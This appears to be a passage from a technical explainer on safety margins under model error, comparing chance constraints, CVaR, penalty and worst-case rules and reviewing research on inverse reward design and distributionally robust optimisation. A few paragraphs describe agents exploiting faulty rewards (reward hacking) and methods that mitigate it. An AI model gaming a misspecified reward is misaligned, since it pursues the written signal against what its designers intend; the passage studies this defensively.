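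Some of these errors do more harm than others. In the aim-point task, a penalty that is wrong by a factor of two makes little difference, but noise 50% stronger than assumed can multiply the violation probability by six or more. If the designer leaves out a region, none of the rules avoids it.

### Stronger noise and a misplaced edge

Suppose the designer sets each rule for σ = 1 and the agent keeps the resulting margin, but the true σ is 1.5. Or suppose σ is right, but the true edge is 0.5 nearer to the aim point than the designer thinks. A constant steering error of 0.5 towards the region would have the same effect as the misplaced edge.

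| Rule, set for σ = 1 | Margin | Violation probability as designed | If σ is 1.5 | If the edge is 0.5 nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty, K = 10 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| Chance constraint, 1% | 2.33 | 1% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Limit on CVaR of depth, 1% | 2.67 | 0.38% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Expected penalty, K = 100 | 2.72 | 0.33% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Worst case, errors of at most 3σ | 3.00 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.6% |

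The worst-case rule has the lowest violation probability in both cases, but only because it started with the widest margin. Any other rule tuned to give the same margin would have the same violation probability.

When the noise is stronger than the designer assumed, the violation probability grows by a larger factor for rules with wider margins. It rises by a factor of about 3 for K = 10, 6 for the 1% limit and 17 for the worst-case rule. Under a limit of 0.01%, it rises to 0.66%, or 66 times the limit. Strict limits depend on how often very large errors happen, and the designer usually has the least data about those.

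The shape of the noise matters for the same reason. Suppose σ is 1, as assumed, but the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. The margin for a 1% limit then allows entry in 1.9% of landings, and the margin for a 0.01% limit allows it in 0.26%.

Errors in the boundary are most dangerous for a precise agent. With σ = 0.1, a 1% limit requires a margin of only 0.23. If the edge is 0.5 nearer than the designer thinks, the aim point is inside the region, and so are 99.6% of landings.

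Overestimating the noise isn't always safe either. Under a chance constraint it only adds travel, but an agent with K = 10 keeps no margin if its designer believes σ is 4, so it enters half the time even if σ is really 1.

In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) used a small simulation to test how errors in the boundary distances and in the motion model affect a planner. The planner samples many possible movements, discards those that break a constraint and refines the rest. With exact distances to an obstacle and to the edge of the workspace, the agent reached its goal safely. With random errors added to those distances, it stopped far short of the goal. With exact distances but a motion model with an 80% error in speed, it reached the goal but violated the constraints in three of five runs.

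They conclude that errors in the constraint signal cause excessive caution and errors in the motion model cause false confidence. The evidence is thin, with five runs per condition, and the claim about caution probably holds only if the errors are random. A planner that rejects a movement if any step looks unsafe will reject many safe movements when its readings fluctuate. But an edge that is consistently 0.5 nearer than the planner estimates would lead to violations, as in the aim-point task.

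### When the agent measures the noise and replans

The type of rule does matter if the agent discovers the true noise and recalculates its margin. Suppose a designer wants to limit the violation probability to 1% and sets a penalty of 37.5, which achieves this at σ = 1. If σ later rises to 2 and the agent knows this, it widens its margin from 2.33 to 4.01, but its violation probability rises to 2.2%. Under an explicit 1% limit, it would have widened the margin to 4.65 and kept the probability at 1%.

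Whether 2.2% is a failure depends on where the penalty came from. If an entry does as much harm as 37.5 units of travel, accepting more risk is correct, because avoiding entries now takes more travel. The stricter margin would raise the average total of travel and penalties from 4.85 to 5.03. But if the designer chose 37.5 only because it gave 1% in testing, there is no reason to keep it when the noise changes.

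A worst-case rule has a similar problem if the designer wrote the bound as a fixed distance. When σ doubles from 1 to 2, a fixed margin of 3 lets the violation probability rise from 0.13% to 6.7%. If the bound was written as 3σ, the margin grows to 6 and the probability stays at 0.13%.

### Wrong prices

In the aim-point task, moderate errors in K raise an agent's average total cost only slightly, because the margin grows slowly with the penalty. If σ is 1 and the true penalty is 100, the lowest possible average total cost is 3.05. An agent trained with K = 50 averages 3.17, and one trained with K = 200 averages 3.11.

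Larger errors in the penalty K raise the true average loss further above its minimum, especially when K is set too low. If K is set to 10 when it should be 100, the average loss is 6.47, more than twice the minimum. If K is set to 100 when it should be 10, the average loss is 2.75, against a minimum of 2.14. A designer who is unsure of the penalty by a factor of ten should therefore lean towards the higher value.

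In the four-route task, an agent can only choose among routes, so a wrong penalty either changes its choice or has no effect. For example, the designer might enter the wrong penalty for the region beside routes B and C, where the true penalty is 1000.

| Penalty entered | Expected penalty | Chance constraint, 1% | CVaR at 5% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | B | B | B | D |
| 1000 (correct) | A | B | C | D |
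| 10,000 | A | B | C or D | D |

The expected-penalty agent switches from A to B when the entered penalty falls below 500, and its true average total cost rises from 0.5 to 1. The CVaR agent switches from C to B when the entered penalty falls below about 303, and its true CVaR rises from 6.2 to 20. Setting the penalty too low therefore does more harm to the CVaR agent, which the designer meant to be cautious.

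The chance constraint gives the same route every time because it doesn't use the penalty. This is an advantage if the penalty is wrong for the region on route A. If the true penalty there is 1000 instead of 10, the expected-penalty agent still takes A, with a true average penalty of 50, while the 1% limit rules A out.

In some tasks, no single penalty weight works. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues also built a navigation task in which a forbidden disk blocks a lane, so the agent has to leave the lane or cross the disk to reach its goal. One version of the planner used the same weight for both constraints. With weights from 0.05 to 2, the agent reached the goal in all 20 runs but entered the disk every time. With a weight of 5, it entered the disk in only three runs but reached the goal in only two.

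When the disk had 25 times the weight of the lane, all 20 runs reached the goal without touching the disk. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues got the same result without weights by ranking the constraints and relaxing the lower-ranked one first. Their weighted versions score average distance from the disk over the planned movement, so extra distance at one moment can offset crossing the disk at another. A fixed penalty for any entry into the disk might have worked better.

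A small error in a reward or penalty can also become serious if it recurs at every step. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final goal. The final goal has a large reward M, but reaching it means spending a very long time in a common state. If the designer mistakenly gives a reward of M/20 for each step at the intermediate goal, an agent that maximises average reward stays there. A penalty region with a small positive reward per step could trap an agent in the same way.

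### A region that nobody listed

If the designer of the four-route task doesn't know about the 1000-point region, route B appears to have no travel cost and no risk, and all four rules choose it. Its true average total cost is 1, and its true worst case is 1000. The designer can't correct this by raising K, tightening the probability limit, shrinking the tail fraction or assuming larger errors, because these settings affect only the regions listed in the cost function. If B passed through the middle of the unlisted region, the agent would enter that region in every run.

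*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer expects it to meet only grass and dirt. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward function doesn't cover, and may drive straight into it. Execution noise doesn't cause this failure, so a rule for handling such noise can't prevent it.

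One remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. This approach assumes that she probably chose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. If that environment contained no lava, a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it, so the robot can't tell which she meant. It therefore samples many reward functions that fit the evidence and plans for the worst of them.

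For example, suppose that a shortcut across one square of lava saves 3, and that the sampled reward functions assign the square values of −10, 0 and +10. On average the shortcut gains 3, so a robot that maximises average reward takes it. In the worst case it loses 7, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. The worst case here is taken over what the designer might want, so the robot goes around even if its movements are exact.

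In a simulated grid world where lava appeared only in the test maps, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no sensor reading that identified lava. The task was much harder when the robot first had to classify each square as grass, dirt or target, because it could mistake lava for a target.

The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They expected that asking the designer further questions would be important, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to choose the cautious policy, such as taking the worst reward separately in each state or once for the whole path. In the 2017 experiments, taking it separately in each state was substantially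 more reliable, because no single sampled reward function had to capture the worst value of every terrain at once.

A more recent approach doesn't require a model of how the designer chose the reward. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, such as an existing controller, and assume a known correlation between the written reward and the true one in the situations that this policy encounters. Their agent plans for the worst reward function with that correlation. The true reward could be arbitrarily bad in situations the reference policy never encounters, so their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations it does encounter. They report better worst-case returns than an earlier method in five environments.

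Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. The proposed method gives less weight to rewards where several value estimates disagree or where human raters do. It reduced such exploitation by up to 93.6% in simulations with artificial raters. The method assumes that large mistakes in the reward coincide with disagreement, so it may miss a hazard, such as lava, that every rater forgets.

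### Limits that hold for a whole set of noise distributions

Designers have a more direct remedy for a wrong noise model. A distributionally robust chance constraint applies the probability limit to every noise distribution in a chosen set:

maximum over P in the set of P(entry) ≤ δ.

A set containing only one distribution gives the ordinary chance constraint. A common choice is the set of all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) traces the use of this set in operations research to a 1958 paper by Scarf on how much stock to order when demand is uncertain.

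For the aim-point task, the required margin follows from Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality that the Canary algorithm uses. The proof is short. The agent enters when the error ε is below −a. For any t ≥ 0, this means that t − ε is greater than a + t, so its square is greater than (a + t)². The average of (t − ε)² is σ² + t², because ε has mean zero. Markov's inequality then gives

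P(entry) ≤ (σ² + t²)/(a + t)².

The bound is tightest at t = σ²/a, where it equals σ²/(σ² + a²). Setting this equal to δ gives

a = σ √((1 − δ)/δ).

Comden, Zamzam and Bernstein (2021), in *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization*, state the same factor for linear constraints with many random variables.

| Limit δ | Margin, normal noise | Margin, symmetric noise with a single peak | Margin, any noise with the same σ |
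|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64σ | 2.11σ | 4.36σ |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.71σ | 9.95σ |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 14.9σ | 31.6σ |
| 0.01% | 3.72σ | 47.1σ | 100σ |

With σ = 1 and K = 10, the travel needed for the 9.95σ margin at the 1% limit counts about as much against the agent as one certain entry into the region. If the agent kept the 2.33σ margin for normal noise, the least favourable noise in the set would take it into the region in 15.6% of landings. The middle column, which uses an inequality due to Gauss, shows how much smaller the margin can be when the designer knows the general shape of the noise. Knowing the largest possible error can reduce the margin further, because a margin equal to that error is enough for any limit.

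The extra distance grows with the number of obstacles. *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints* (2020) divides the allowed risk among obstacles and applies this factor to each one. With a total risk limit of 1% split equally among ten obstacles, the robot must stay 31.6σ from each, compared with 3.09σ for Gaussian noise, so it might find no route through a crowded room.

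The guarantee still depends on σ. If the designer sets the margin at 9.95 and σ is 1.5 instead of 1, the least favourable noise takes the agent into the region in 2.2% of landings. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (2021) reviews methods that allow for errors in the estimated mean and covariance, and *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to complex-valued problems. In the aim-point task, suppose the average error may be up to 0.5 towards the region and σ may be as high as 1.5. If the shape of the noise is unknown, a 1% limit requires a margin of 0.5 + 9.95 × 1.5, or 15.4. If the designer is confident that the noise is normal, 0.5 + 2.33 × 1.5, or 4.0, is enough. Uncertainty about the shape of the noise adds far more to the margin here than uncertainty about its size or the position of the edge.

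### Learning the set from data

Designers usually have to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and Comden and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when estimates replace the true values. Suppose 2% of errors carry the agent 7σ towards the region and the rest all move it the same small distance away. A sample of 100 test landings has a 13% chance of including no large error. In that case the estimated standard deviation is zero, the formula requires no margin, and the agent enters the region in 2% of landings, although the limit is 1%.

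Comden and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding terms that depend on a known range for the noise and shrink as the sample grows. Their method was not much more conservative than others on a sports-betting problem, but it can be very conservative in the aim-point task. If errors stay within 5σ in either direction, their formula gives a margin of about 21σ with 10,000 samples and 11.6σ with a million. A designer who knows that range would do better to keep a margin of 5σ, which rules out entry.

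Another approach uses the whole sample instead of two summary numbers. The set contains every distribution within some Wasserstein distance θ of the observed landings. This distance is the smallest average distance the landings must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2022) gives a simple test for whether a decision meets the limit for every distribution in the set. For a 1% limit, the 1% of sampled landings closest to the region must be at least θ/0.01 away from it on average, counting any landing inside as zero.

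If the sample looks normal with σ = 1, and θ is 0.01, the closest 1% of landings must be 1 unit from the region on average, which requires a margin of about 3.67. With θ = 0.05, the margin rises to about 7.67. A small average shift can require a much larger margin because an adversary can concentrate the whole shift on the few landings nearest the edge.

Finding the best decision under this rule is NP-hard in general. The usual approximation is again a CVaR limit on signed depth, applied to every distribution in the set. This limit is equivalent to the chance constraint if the best decision leaves no sampled landing inside the region. Chen and colleagues also prove that this approximation and two common alternatives can give arbitrarily poor results in other cases.

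The set has to be large enough to contain the true distribution. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier planners of its type treated θ as a setting to tune, which doesn't ensure this. It calculates θ from recorded runs of the robot, given a known range for the noise. For robots with linear dynamics, the deviation from the planned path doesn't depend on the path, so the same recordings work for every map. The set also shrinks towards the true distribution as data accumulate, whereas a set based only on the mean and standard deviation stays the same size.

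This took 100 million samples in tests on a system with four state variables. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of variables, so the method learns separate sets for the quantities that matter, such as the robot's position on the floor.

Learning agents face the same problem when the real environment differs from the one they trained in. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes that researchers have usually studied robust training without constraints, and constrained training assuming a fixed environment. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two. It trained a simulated running robot with random disturbances of strength 2.0 and tested it at 1.5. The robot stayed within its safety limit and received more reward than agents trained by other methods,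 although it had received less during training. Because the test disturbances were weaker than those in training, the experiment doesn't show what happens when the designer underestimates the noise.
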